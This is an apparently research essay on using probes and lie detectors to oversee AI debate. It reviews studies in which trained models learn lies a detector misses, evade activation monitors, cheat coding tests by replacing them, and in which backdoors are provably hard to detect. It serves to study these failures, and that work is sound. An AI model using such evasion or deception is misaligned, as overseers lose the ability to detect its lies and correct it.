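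*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several label-free methods on the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. It also tested probes trained with labels on a much easier task, judging which of two numbers is larger. In one test, the model had to identify the correct solution to a school maths problem, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. This fits the toy example, in which the stronger feature has more influence on the probe, since a supervisor's agreement appears to be a strong feature.

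In another test, the task was to label politicians' statements as factually correct or incorrect. Nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. On a mixture of maths solutions and political opinions, the methods assigned about as much confidence to their labels for the opinions as to those for the maths, so they would give an overseer little warning that a debater had no settled view of its conclusion. Combining several methods helped with some of these problems but solved none reliably.

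One result supports the third premise. The number-comparison probe was trained without any computer commands, but on the larger model it ranked malicious commands below safe ones with an AUROC of 0.87. On the smaller model the AUROC was only 0.67. A probe can evidently work on a task very different from its training task, but this kind of probe was not reliable across all the tests.

### Evidence that easy questions can be enough

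The best evidence for the third premise comes from models that researchers trained to give wrong answers. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. In Bob's arithmetic, for example, a sum counted as right if its first digit was one too high. They trained probes only on Alice prompts with the easiest quarter of the questions, then tested them on Bob prompts with the hardest quarter.

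The best type of probe recovered 75% of the difference in AUROC between a probe that followed Bob's errors and one that followed the truth, which gave it an AUROC of just under 0.8. The activations still contained information about the correct answer when the model gave a wrong one, and a probe trained only on easy, honest examples could extract much of it. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% when trained on the same easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the examples. In both cases the researchers used labels only to decide which of the method's two groups meant "true", so the difference came from the choice of training examples.

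However, Alice's labels ruled out the error Christiano and colleagues worry about. They marked a sum as false when it was wrong in Bob's way, so a probe that predicted Bob's opinion would have done badly in training. Mallen and colleagues point out that the labels still didn't distinguish between the correct answer and whatever the model was about to output. The probes mostly tracked the correct answer. To test for the human simulator, researchers would need to train probes only on questions where Alice and Bob agreed, then test them on questions where they disagreed.

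Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong answers without deciding what the right ones were. They recorded the typical pattern of probe scores across a model's layers on Alice's easy questions, then flagged any question whose pattern was far from it. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a related approach, which aims to separate cases in which the diamond "actually" stays in the vault from cases in which it only appears to. An overseer of debates could flag a conclusion that the debater reached in an unusual way. But the overseer would have to set the threshold using easy cases, and an honest debater may also process a hard question unusually.

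### Probes that learned from a narrow set of lies

A probe can also fail on cases that people can easily label, if its training examples are too much alike. Kumar (2026) studied this in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, a single-author preprint, using four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to give a false answer. Kumar trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of each answer. On new answers of the same kind, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.998 for every model.

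He then added a style instruction to both prompts, such as to answer like a pirate, like a small child or with heavy sarcasm. Across eight styles, the mean AUROC fell to 0.652 for the smallest model, 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model, 0.609 for the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the largest, which is no better than chance. Kumar's explanation is that the original probes had partly learned differences in style between honest and false answers. The larger models followed the style instructions more faithfully, which erased those differences.

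Kumar tried to repair the probes by adding examples in four of the styles to their training data, then tested the probes on the other four styles. For the largest model, he also changed the layer that the probe read, so the results may not be due to the added examples alone.

| Style not used in training | First probe, layer 27 | Plain training data, layer 34 | Varied training data, layer 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
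| Shakespearean | 0.534 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike | 0.441 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Slang | 0.476 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sarcastic | 0.489 | 0.793 | 0.932 |
| Mean | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

Most of the recovery from 0.485 came with the change of layer, though Kumar attributes the collapse entirely to the narrow training data. The fair test of varied data is between the two probes at layer 34, where it raised the mean from 0.921 to 0.983, with a large gain on sarcastic answers. Both layers looked nearly perfect on ordinary answers, so a developer who had tested only those would not have known that one was a bad choice.

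The probes also generalized poorly from one type of deception to another. For the largest model, the probe trained on false factual answers had an AUROC of 0.460 on deceptive role-play and 0.147 on a benchmark in which the model's answer contradicts its estimated belief. A score as low as 0.147 means the probe usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones. More varied styles don't address this, and an overseer of debates would apply the probe to yet another type of deception.

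Kumar's most important finding for debate is that when models were told to lie but gave the correct answer anyway, the probes flagged those answers just as readily as lies. Such failures were common, and between 29% and 41% of the supposedly false answers contained the right one. For the largest model, the AUROC was 1.000 when the model had lied and 0.998 when it had given the correct answer despite the instruction. The division between the two groups is rough, since it relied on a simple text search that counted "World War II" as a lie because the expected answer was "WWII". Even so, a probe that detected false statements should have scored much worse on the second group. Kumar thinks the probes most likely detect that a model is under an instruction to deceive, though they may be detecting an intention to deceive that the instruction produced.

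Such a probe could be useful if the deceptive instruction came from someone the overseer didn't know about. But in a debate, the overseer may give both debaters the same instruction to defend an assigned answer. Like a probe that responds to role-play, it then couldn't tell which debater was lying. Kumar tested only lies he had asked for, in one family of models, so his results don't show how a probe would respond to a debater that had learned in training to argue dishonestly.

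### Failures without concealment

The probes that failed in these experiments had learned a different feature because their training data didn't rule it out. No model was hiding anything from a probe, and developers hadn't trained any of the models on a detector's verdicts. The information the researchers wanted was often easy to read. Farquhar and colleagues found that probes trained on correct labels still worked well in the experiments with Alice's opinions. Mallen and colleagues found that probes trained on the right answers could read the truth from final-layer activations almost as well in Bob's contexts (AUROC 0.862) as in Alice's (0.867).

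The probe's error therefore has a different cause from the problem with an obfuscated argument, whose flaw stays hidden because finding it takes too much computation. A probe that predicts a supervisor's opinion may need only different weights to report the debater's belief instead. In the toy example, a probe with weights (4, 0) is no harder to compute than one with weights (0, 4). But the overseer lacks the labels that would show which weights to use.

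The obfuscation problem and the problem of whose belief a probe reports arise in the same cases, because nobody can label an argument that nobody can check. A probe that had learned the supervisor's opinion would add nothing to the judge's own opinion, but would appear to confirm it independently. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because label-free methods are most useful where there are no known answers to test them against.

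## What happens to a detector of lies when models are trained on its verdicts

The models in those experiments had no incentive to fool a probe. The fourth premise of the belief-reading argument concerns models that have one, because it requires a detector to keep working after developers train models in its presence. A debater has this incentive whenever the judge consults a probe.

A model can pass the probe by telling the truth or while still lying. The toy probe with weights (2, −1) flagged Lie 1, at 0.98, but missed Lie 4, at 0.27, so a model could pass by switching from Lie 1 to Lie 4, with no change to its internals. It could also keep telling Lie 1 while training moves its activations across the probe's boundary. Both cases produce obfuscated activations, which the monitor classifies as harmless although the model is lying. A developer can address the first case by adding more lies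 like Lie 4 to the probe's training data, but in the second case the model's internals may shift again to get past the repaired probe.

A developer who keeps a copy of the original model can measure how much each route contributed. Let s(M, y) be the probe's score when model M processes text y. If training turns the model M₀ into M₁, and its usual answer y₀ into y₁, the score changes by

s(M₁, y₁) − s(M₀, y₀) = [s(M₀, y₁) − s(M₀, y₀)] + [s(M₁, y₁) − s(M₀, y₁)]

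The first bracket measures the effect of changing the text while the model stays the same. The second measures the effect of changing the model while the text stays the same, which *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) calls representation drift. Suppose the toy model switches from Lie 1 to Lie 4, and training also moves its activations on Lie 4 from (1, 2) to (1, 3), where the score is 0.12. Of the 0.86 fall in the score, 0.71 comes from the choice of text and 0.15 from drift.

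In published stress tests, such as those in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026), models have behaved harmfully without the monitor flagging it, though some monitor designs were harder to evade than others. Researchers designed these tests to defeat the monitor, but an overseer also needs to know how often ordinary training would do so by accident.

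### Reward, selection and a model's own aims

A detector puts the most direct pressure on a model when its verdicts affect the model's reward. A developer can subtract points whenever the detector flags an answer, or let the detector influence the people or programs that label the training data. The model then receives feedback on thousands of answers and can learn which ones pass.

Choosing among finished models puts less pressure on a detector than training against it does. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* illustrates the difference with a search for a French speaker. Someone who asks people to translate a phrase into French, and picks the first who can, will probably find a French speaker. If he first puts up a poster offering a million pounds to anyone who can say that phrase in French, the next passer-by will look up the translation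 and learn it. The test is the same, but people who don't speak French now have a reason to prepare and know which phrase to learn.

The reliability of selection depends on how many of the candidate models are aligned. In the post's main scenario, 90% of the available training ideas produce a misaligned model. If aligned models pass the test 90% of the time and misaligned ones 10%, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10%. The post also considers a pessimistic case in which only 1% of models are aligned, and these are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones. Passing then raises the chance that a model is aligned from 1% to about 2%, so the developer would almost certainly pick a misaligned model, even though no model had learned to evade the test.

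Keeping one model out of ten conveys at most about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10) of information about the detector, far less than a training run with many thousands of scored answers can convey. But selection becomes harder to distinguish from training if the developer studies each failure and adjusts the next training run until a model passes. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that developers should decide case by case, because some measures of alignment are more useful in training and others are more useful when kept out of it.

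A model might also try to fool a detector that was never used in its training. If it had a goal that its developers would remove, and knew that a probe would read its activations, it would have a reason to look harmless. The main experiments on lie detectors don't test this case, since their models had only a reward to learn from.

### A lie detector that helps label the data

Cundy and Gleave studied indirect reward pressure, in which a detector affects the labels. They imagined a developer with cheap reviewers, who prefer a plausible lie to the truth, and expensive reviewers, who recognize the lie. The developer can't afford to send every answer to the expensive reviewers, so it uses a lie detector to choose which ones they check.

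The experiment used DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 invented conversations. Each contains some facts given to an AI system, a user's question and two possible answers, one truthful and one that contradicts the facts. In one conversation, an app has recommended unsuitable content to underage users, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, while the deceptive one says that all is well and mentions a 12% rise in use.

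Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the conversations to build the detector, 5% for the final tests and the remaining 58,500 to train models. The detector was a linear probe applied to the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the answer, and it had an AUROC of 0.993. They could vary its true positive rate from about 35% to 99.8% by moving the threshold, but at rates above 99% it wrongly flagged more than 10% of truthful answers.

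The probe also worked on some unfamiliar wording, giving very high lie scores to a Russian translation of one lie and to a rhyming version. But a lie that the researchers worded by hand to evade it scored only 0.07, so the probe had blind spots that a model could find.

No people took part in the labelling. Cundy and Gleave gave an undetected lie a reward of +2, a truthful answer +1 and a detected lie −1, and simulated the reviewers' choice between the two answers with a standard formula:

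P(reviewer prefers the truth) = e^(R_truth) / (e^(R_truth) + e^(R_lie))

The simulated reviewers therefore preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time, and a detected lie about 12% of the time. (The paper gives 5% for the second figure, which doesn't follow from the formula.) A second network, called a reward model, learned from such choices to score answers, and its scores supplied the reward for the final training. The model being trained never received the detector's score, so the reward model was its only way to learn which kinds of lies the detector missed.

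### When lying stops paying

If the detector catches a share p of a model's lies, the average reward for lying is

p × (−1) + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 − 3p

A truthful answer always earns a reward of 1. A lie earns 2 − 3p on average, where p is the chance that the detector catches it, so telling the truth earns more once the detector catches over a third of lies. By this calculation, even a poor detector should make models honest.

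A harsher penalty for detected lies lowers the break-even point further. The break-even point is (U − T) / (U − D), where U is the reward for an undetected lie, T the reward for the truth and D the reward for a detected lie. Changing D from −1 to −9 lowers the break-even point from 33% to 9%.

All of this assumes that the model can't choose lies the detector is more likely to miss. Suppose the detector always catches four kinds of lie and always misses a fifth, and all five are equally common in the data. It catches 80% of lies overall, so a model that picks among the five kinds at random earns −0.4 per lie on average, but a model that tells only the fifth kind earns 2 every time. No penalty for detected lies can change that. The developer therefore needs to know the detection rate for the lies the model ends up telling, and can't measure it before training.

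Expert reviews of randomly chosen answers don't have this weakness, but deterring lies that way takes more reviews. Cundy and Gleave consider 120,000 answers, 10% of them lies, and a detector that catches 80% of the lies and flags 5% of the truthful answers. Experts would have to label about 3,000 answers to find 300 lies to train the detector, then review the 15,000 answers it flagged. If they spread the same 18,000 reviews at random, they would see only 15% of the lies, and the average reward for lying would be 2 − 3 × 0.15 = 1.55. Using the detector removes the incentive to lie with the same number of reviews, as long as the model doesn't learn to avoid detection.

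Wong and colleagues measured how much it matters whether a monitor's errors follow a pattern. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on coding problems in which it could cheat by replacing the tests. They simulated some monitors by taking the correct verdicts and flipping a share of them at random, which left no pattern to learn. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed cheating at least as well as a real probe and a language-model judge that were at least as accurate before training. With the 90% version, cheating earned about 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25, consistent with the break-even reasoning. Against the real monitors, most runs still ended in cheating. A high score on a test set may therefore be a poor guide to how well a detector will work in training.

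### How the trained models behaved

Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods. In GRPO, the model writes eight answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. In DPO, the model learns from fixed pairs of answers in the dataset, without writing any of its own.

With GRPO, the outcome depended sharply on the detector. When it caught less than about 70 to 75% of lies, the trained models lied in over 85% of their answers. DPO kept the rate under 25% for realistic detectors. Three of the trained models show the contrast with the break-even calculation:

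| Training method | Share of lies caught in the data | Expected reward for lying at that rate | Lies in the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 15% |

In the first case, lying should have earned much less reward than telling the truth, but the model lied almost every time. It had found lies that the detector missed, and nearly all of its answers scored below the threshold used in training.

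The original model already lied in about 22% of its answers, often when the instructions said someone was forcing it to. DPO's low rates therefore mean that the training did little harm, which is a weaker result than making a dishonest model honest. GRPO with the 95% detector did cut the rate to well below 22%.

Cundy and Gleave think GRPO is more prone to evasion than DPO because the model can explore, trying several answers to one question and learning directly which wording gets the most reward. With DPO, the model has only one truthful and one deceptive answer to compare, so it is hard to learn which features of a lie got it past the detector.

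Keeping the model close to its starting point also helped. GRPO subtracts a penalty, β × KL, from the reward, where KL measures how far the model's probabilities for its answers have moved from those of a reference model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, the model told undetected lies about 90% of the time when β was below 0.05, and the rate fell steeply as β rose. At β = 0.001, all the answers followed one vague template with a few words changed to suit the question.

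β has so much influence because its effect on the odds of lying is exponential. In theory, the optimal model under this penalty multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by e^(R/β), where R is the reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. An undetected lie earns 1 more in reward than the truth, so training multiplies the odds of such a lie by e^(1/β). If the reference model tells one undetectable lie for every 99 truthful answers, then with β = 0.5 the odds rise about sevenfold and 7% of the answers are lies. With β = 0.1, the odds rise about 22,000-fold and over 99% of the answers are lies.

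β was 0.1 in most of the experiments, including those in which accurate detectors produced honest models, although this calculation predicts that those models would lie too. Cundy and Gleave's explanation is that an accurate detector leaves too few undetected lies in the data for the reward model to learn what they have in common. When the detector caught 88% of lies, one version of the reward model recognised only about 35% of the undetected ones, compared with 55% when the detector caught 70%. They doubt that this accounts for the whole effect, since the share of lies in the trained models' answers rose from about 25% to 90% as the detection rate fell from 88% to 70%.

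If they are right, the honest models were honest partly because the reward model had learned the detector's weaknesses poorly. A reward model that learned them better would remove that protection. Cundy and Gleave found some evidence of this when they trained a reward model on the exact reward for each answer instead of on the reviewers' choices. Models trained with it generally lied more at the same detection rate.

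Many of the evasive models' lies still scored well above typical truthful answers, but not high enough to cross the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a probe that researchers fitted before training and left unchanged. The probe's scores drifted past its cutoff, while its AUROC mostly stayed between 0.92 and 0.99. This is mildly encouraging for debate, because a judge who compares two debaters' scores needs only the ranking to hold. But both debaters would be training against the probe, and neither study tested that.

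### Larger models and unfamiliar data

Some of the same researchers later tested whether the method would get worse as models improve. Probes can usually read the internals of larger models more easily, but a larger reward model may also learn the detector's blind spots faster. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. They adjusted the penalty during training so that every model moved about the same distance from its starting point.

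With a detector that caught 99% of lies in the training data, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14% for the largest. The 14% figure comes from a single run. The decline was statistically robust when the detector caught at least 80% of lies. At lower detection rates, there was marginal evidence of a decline for Llama and none for Qwen.

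The larger models ended up more honest because they started out more honest, which outweighed their stronger incentive to deceive. Before any of this training, the smallest models gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time, often because they invented details, and the largest did so less than 20% of the time. At detection rates of 80% or lower, the reward models of larger systems favored undetected lies more strongly. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that this preference and the model's honesty just before the final stage of training had about equal effects on its final honesty. The trend therefore does not show that larger models are less able to exploit a detector, and a debater trained for many rounds to defend assigned positions might not start out as honest.

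Even 14% is far more undetected lying than a developer would have expected from the detector's reported 1% miss rate alone, although the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 14% is a share of all answers, while the 1% is a share of the lies in the dataset. The researchers also measured the final result at a fixed threshold that flagged answers less readily than the one used in training.

Measuring deception was difficult too. In both studies GPT-4o decided whether an answer was deceptive, but the later study gave it stricter instructions that also covered misleading omissions. For one model trained with a detector that caught 70% of lies, GPT-4o classed 57.5% of answers as deceptive under the older instructions and 74% under the newer ones. A person reviewed the 33 answers that were classed differently and agreed with the newer result 28 times. In one of these, a museum's AI system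 had information that a prized Ming vase was probably a counterfeit. When the curator asked whether the collection was ready for a gala, the system mentioned a new desk but not the vase. Training had favoured lies that are hard for people to classify and for the probe to detect, and the earlier study may have undercounted them.

The method's main weakness was unfamiliar data. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on a dataset of simple true and false statements and on another of models under pressure to lie, then applied them to DolusChat. The final models were about as honest as before, but the detectors raised many more false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues give the false alarm rates at thresholds that catch 90% of lies. The last column shows how likely a flagged answer is to be a lie if half of all answers are lies.

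| Detector | Truthful answers flagged | Chance that a flagged answer is a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, trained on DolusChat | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| Llama, trained on other data | 3.7% to 14% | 87% to 96% |
| Qwen, trained on DolusChat | 1.9% | 98% |
| Qwen, trained on other data | 43% to 67% | 57% to 68% |

In the labelling scheme, a false alarm mostly wastes an expert's time. Even a version that rejects every flagged answer without consulting an expert produced about as much undetected deception as the original. In a debate, a false alarm could make an honest debater lose, and a flag from the worst detector would be barely more reliable than a coin toss. The overseer would also have to use the detector on unfamiliar data, because nobody can label the obfuscated arguments it would need to classify.

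Detectors trained on other models' answers did badly on answers the model had written itself. At high detection rates, they flagged more than half of the 8-billion-parameter model's truthful answers. Training the detectors on the model's own answers largely fixed this.

But most of the lies in those answers came from models that the researchers had instructed to deceive, and the detector separated these from truthful answers almost perfectly. The models told the rest without any such instruction, and at its working threshold the detector flagged 9% of these for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% for the 70-billion-parameter model. This fits Kumar's suspicion that probes often detect an instruction to deceive. Hollinsworth and colleagues don't conclude that the detector is broken, because many of the uninstructed lies were subtle, and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as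 the truthful answer did. Even so, a debater that learned dishonest habits in training may resemble the uninstructed models more than the instructed ones.

### The untested route through altered internals

In both studies, the researchers scored each new answer by feeding its text to the original model, not the model in training, and applying the probe to the original model's activations. Because the activations always came from M₀, the second bracket in the equation above was zero, and only the choice of text could change the score. The labels were also complete before the final training began, and the reward model took only text as input, so a model could not have raised its reward by altering its internals while writing the same answer.

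The models in Cundy and Gleave's experiment therefore evaded the detector through their wording. The results refute the fourth premise in its simplest form, because a detector that performed well before training missed most of the lies afterwards. This outcome isn't inevitable, since accurate detectors and cautious training produced mostly honest models. But neither study tests whether a probe on the trained model's own activations would stay accurate if the model were rewarded for passing it, and the belief-reading argument depends on such a probe.

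Hollinsworth and colleagues checked whether reading the original model had made their results look better. For the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, they trained a new probe on the final model's activations and measured the rate of undetected deception again. The rates were the same within the normal variation between runs. This suggests that the final models' internals had not become much harder to read, but training did not reward such a change.

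Wong and colleagues created that incentive by making a probe on the model's current activations part of the reward. The model first adopted forms of cheating that the probe already missed. Its internals began to shift only after cheating had become common, and an ordinary penalty was enough to cause the shift. A developer who looked only at the final model would have seen both effects at once and could have mistaken the cause. In runs where the probe was trained on other kinds of data, the score drifted by an average of −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

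A second probe, trained on examples of cheating from three earlier runs, was much more effective. When Wong and colleagues repeated those three runs with the probe in place, no cheating took hold and the drift was zero. In seven new runs that differed mainly in the order of the training data, the probe still suppressed cheating, but the drift was −0.32. The probe was becoming less reliable at reading the model's internals, and an overseer who planned to use it later as an alarm could not have detected this from the model's behaviour alone.

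These experiments were about cheating on code by a small model that wrote no reasoning before its answers. They show that both routes can occur in ordinary training, but not how often a larger model would learn to misreport its beliefs in a debate.

If the detector reads a frozen copy of the original model, as it did in Cundy and Gleave's work, the model being trained gets no reward for changing its own internals. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used the same arrangement to reduce false claims by Gemma 3 12B. Probes on the frozen model scored the trained model's attempts to withdraw or correct doubtful statements. The complete system, which also chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction, made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims initially, and the rest came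 from corrections. The researchers work for Goodfire, an interpretability company, and were testing their own method. Their result is still a useful counterexample to the view that training on a probe always backfires, though their labels, unlike Cundy and Gleave's, gave no bonus for undetected falsehoods.

A frozen copy is less useful in a debate. In DolusChat the facts are in the prompt, so any model that reads the conversation can tell that an answer contradicts them. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor that simply read the text would probably do better there than a probe. The reader of an obfuscated argument has no such facts to check it against. In the RSA example, a debater knows that its conclusion is false because it has run a primality test, which it needn't mention in its argument. A frozen copy that reads only the transcript hasn't run the test and may have no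 opinion about the conclusion. Its activations can show how another reader responds to the argument, but only the debater's own activations can show what the debater knows, and those are the ones training can alter.

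## Whether some internal mechanisms are as hard to detect as flaws in arguments

Interpretability would have the same problem as debate in the strong sense only if a network could contain something that no inspector with a realistic amount of computation could find, even with access to every weight and activation. None of these probe failures shows that this is possible.

The argument that it can has three premises:

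1. A neural network can carry out essentially any efficient computation.
2. Some efficient computations have a property that no efficient inspector can detect.
3. Training could produce a network with such a property.

"Efficient" means running in polynomial time, the same limit complexity theorists put on the judge in debate. The premise about what networks can compute is the least disputed. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* (2024) notes that Boolean circuits, which are built from simple logic gates, are about as expressive as neural networks, so results about circuits are relevant to networks. Most of the work on the other two premises also comes from this group, which Christiano leads.

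### Two reasons for passing the same test

In the vault example, the predicted footage can look right because the diamond is safe or because someone has faked the picture. In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (Alignment Research Center, 2022), Christiano asks whether an inspector can always tell these causes apart by examining the predictor's internal computation. His hardest test case comes from number theory.

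The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime. It takes a random number a below n and divides aⁿ by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. Primes always pass. Most composite numbers soon fail if the test is repeated with new values of a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

The number 561 passes the test because of a coincidence among its prime factors, 3, 11 and 17, and not because it lacks smaller factors, as a prime does. If a prime p doesn't divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For 3, 11 and 17, the exponents p − 1 are 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. So a⁵⁶⁰ also leaves a remainder of 1, and a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a. If p does divide a, both a⁵⁶¹ and a leave a remainder of 0. Since a⁵⁶¹ and a have the same remainder when divided by each of the three primes, they also have the same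 remainder when divided by 561.

There are 1,229 primes below 10,000 and only seven Carmichael numbers, so the test would rarely be wrong about a number picked at random. A search can still find the exceptions. Suppose someone looks for a "prime" between 10 and 1,000 whose digits add up to a multiple of 3, and accepts any number that passes the test for every a. Every number with such digits is divisible by 3, so no real prime qualifies, and the only result is the Carmichael number 561. Christiano has the same concern about an AI system that searches for actions with good predicted footage. If faking the footage is easier than protecting the diamond, the search may find mostly actions that fake it.

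Mathematicians can tell the two kinds of number apart with the Miller–Rabin test, which halves the exponent and checks the earlier remainders. With a = 2, dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves 1, but dividing 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. So 67² also leaves 1 when divided by 561 (67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1). If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only remainders whose squares leave 1, so 561 is composite.

People knew the Fermat test long before the 1970s, when they first had an efficient test that excludes Carmichael numbers. Christiano sees no obvious way to turn the old test into one of the newer ones automatically. Gradient descent might similarly learn a computation that can work for either of two reasons, while nobody has a way to learn a test that tells those reasons apart.

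He knows of no case in which two clearly distinct mechanisms produce the same output and no known efficient method can tell them apart. It would also be odd for hidden structure to affect a circuit's output without being detectable. But he gives only about a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. A claim about every possible circuit would have consequences throughout mathematics, and the lack of counterexamples is weak evidence because nobody has precisely defined "distinct mechanisms".

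If no efficient method exists, better interpretability can't find one. Debate can't help either if the best predictions come from a model of this kind. In a sense, the model itself doesn't know whether the diamond is safe, so it couldn't answer honestly. Christiano calls this an "extremely weird situation", though he thinks developers should try to prevent the resulting harm whether or not the model knows about it.

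In the RSA example, by contrast, the debater who makes the obfuscated argument has run a primality test, an efficient computation that separates the true conclusion from the false one. An overseer would still have to find the result inside the network, and the network could make this hard.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies how well a backdoor can be hidden from an inspector who has the network's full description. A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently on a particular input, the trigger, and normally on almost everything else. The paper uses backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well as long as it sees signs that it is in training. A debater that argues honestly except on certain questions would be similar.

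Their game uses functions that answer 0 or 1, all drawn from some class F:

1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from D picks the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker, who now knows x*, chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on a random input with probability at most ε.
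4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with a 50% chance, and has to say which. It sees the complete description of the function and can test it on more random inputs.

The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including one who knows the strategy.

Defence is possible because the trigger is chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take two functions that differ on only one input and call either of them the original. The defender would have no way to tell which one was.

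With unlimited computation, the defender's prospects depend on how varied the functions in F are. The standard measure is the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of answers. Up to a constant factor in the second term, the best achievable probability of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − d × ε)

The defender does this by relearning the function from examples. Suppose d is 100 and ε is one in a million. The defender runs the function it received on about 200,000 random inputs and fits a new function to the results. The chance that this sample contains an input on which f and f* differ is at most 20%, so the new function usually gives the answer f would have given on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the answers. If the vote differs from the received function's answer,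 the defender reports a backdoor. With enough repetitions, the chance of an error is provably at most about 0.15%.

This works because a function that differs from f so rarely has to be strange, and learning from samples removes the strangeness. In general, the learning step takes exponential time. An efficient defender can use the same strategy if F is efficiently PAC learnable, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can use random examples to find, with high probability, a function that is almost always right. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable. The reverse isn't true, at least in the idealised model of computation used in the proof, so detecting a backdoor can be easier than learning the function.

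Retraining is a poor remedy for a model that became deceptive through ordinary training, because it might produce the same deception. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues have more hope for defences that examine how the function computed its answer. They found one for decision trees, which apply yes-or-no tests to the input until they reach an end point, called a leaf, that gives the answer.

Suppose every tree in the class has at most 1,000 leaves, all inputs are equally likely, and ε is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. The trigger reaches a leaf j questions deep in the original tree and a leaf k questions deep in the backdoored one. The trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves, and these inputs make up at least 2^−(j+k) of all inputs. That fraction can't exceed ε, so j + k is at least 40, and at least one of the leaves is 20 or more questions deep. A random input reaches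 a leaf that deep in the original tree with probability at most 1,000 / 2²⁰, or about 0.1%. The deep leaf is therefore almost always in the backdoored tree, and the defender can flag any input that takes 20 or more questions.

This defence takes no longer than running the tree once and is a small example of interpretability working as its supporters hope, but it doesn't extend easily to more complicated functions. One idea for logical formulas is to check whether any gate receives an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that defeats this check, because on random inputs every gate receives every possible combination at least an eighth of the time. When the same formula is rewritten in another form, one part of it is active on the trigger and almost never otherwise, so how easy the backdoor is to see depends on how the formula is written.

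For polynomial-size circuits in general, an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing, even if f and f* differ on a single input. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that there is an efficient way to rewrite any program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size it came from. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account of the group's plans, most cryptographers believe that such rewriting is possible.

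If so, the second premise of the hardness argument is true. The inspector can see the whole circuit and the input in question, and still can't tell whether the backdoor is active. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) showed earlier that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a model so that no efficient inspector can tell the model from an ordinary one. In their result, the inspector has no particular input to examine.

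The negative result may not apply to every kind of network. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues left open whether shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, are efficiently defendable. Shallow circuits may be a closer match for a single pass through a network with a fixed number of layers. But a debater that writes a long argument makes many passes, and each one can build on the last.

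Hidden backdoors and obfuscated arguments are both hard to detect because finding the hidden part takes too much computation. In the backdoor game, however, an attacker deliberately inserted the backdoor, chose the model's new answer on the trigger, and holds a secret key that would make the backdoor easy to detect. Nobody holds such a key for an obfuscated argument about RSA-2048, because neither debater knows the factors.

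### Explanations that exist but may be hard to find

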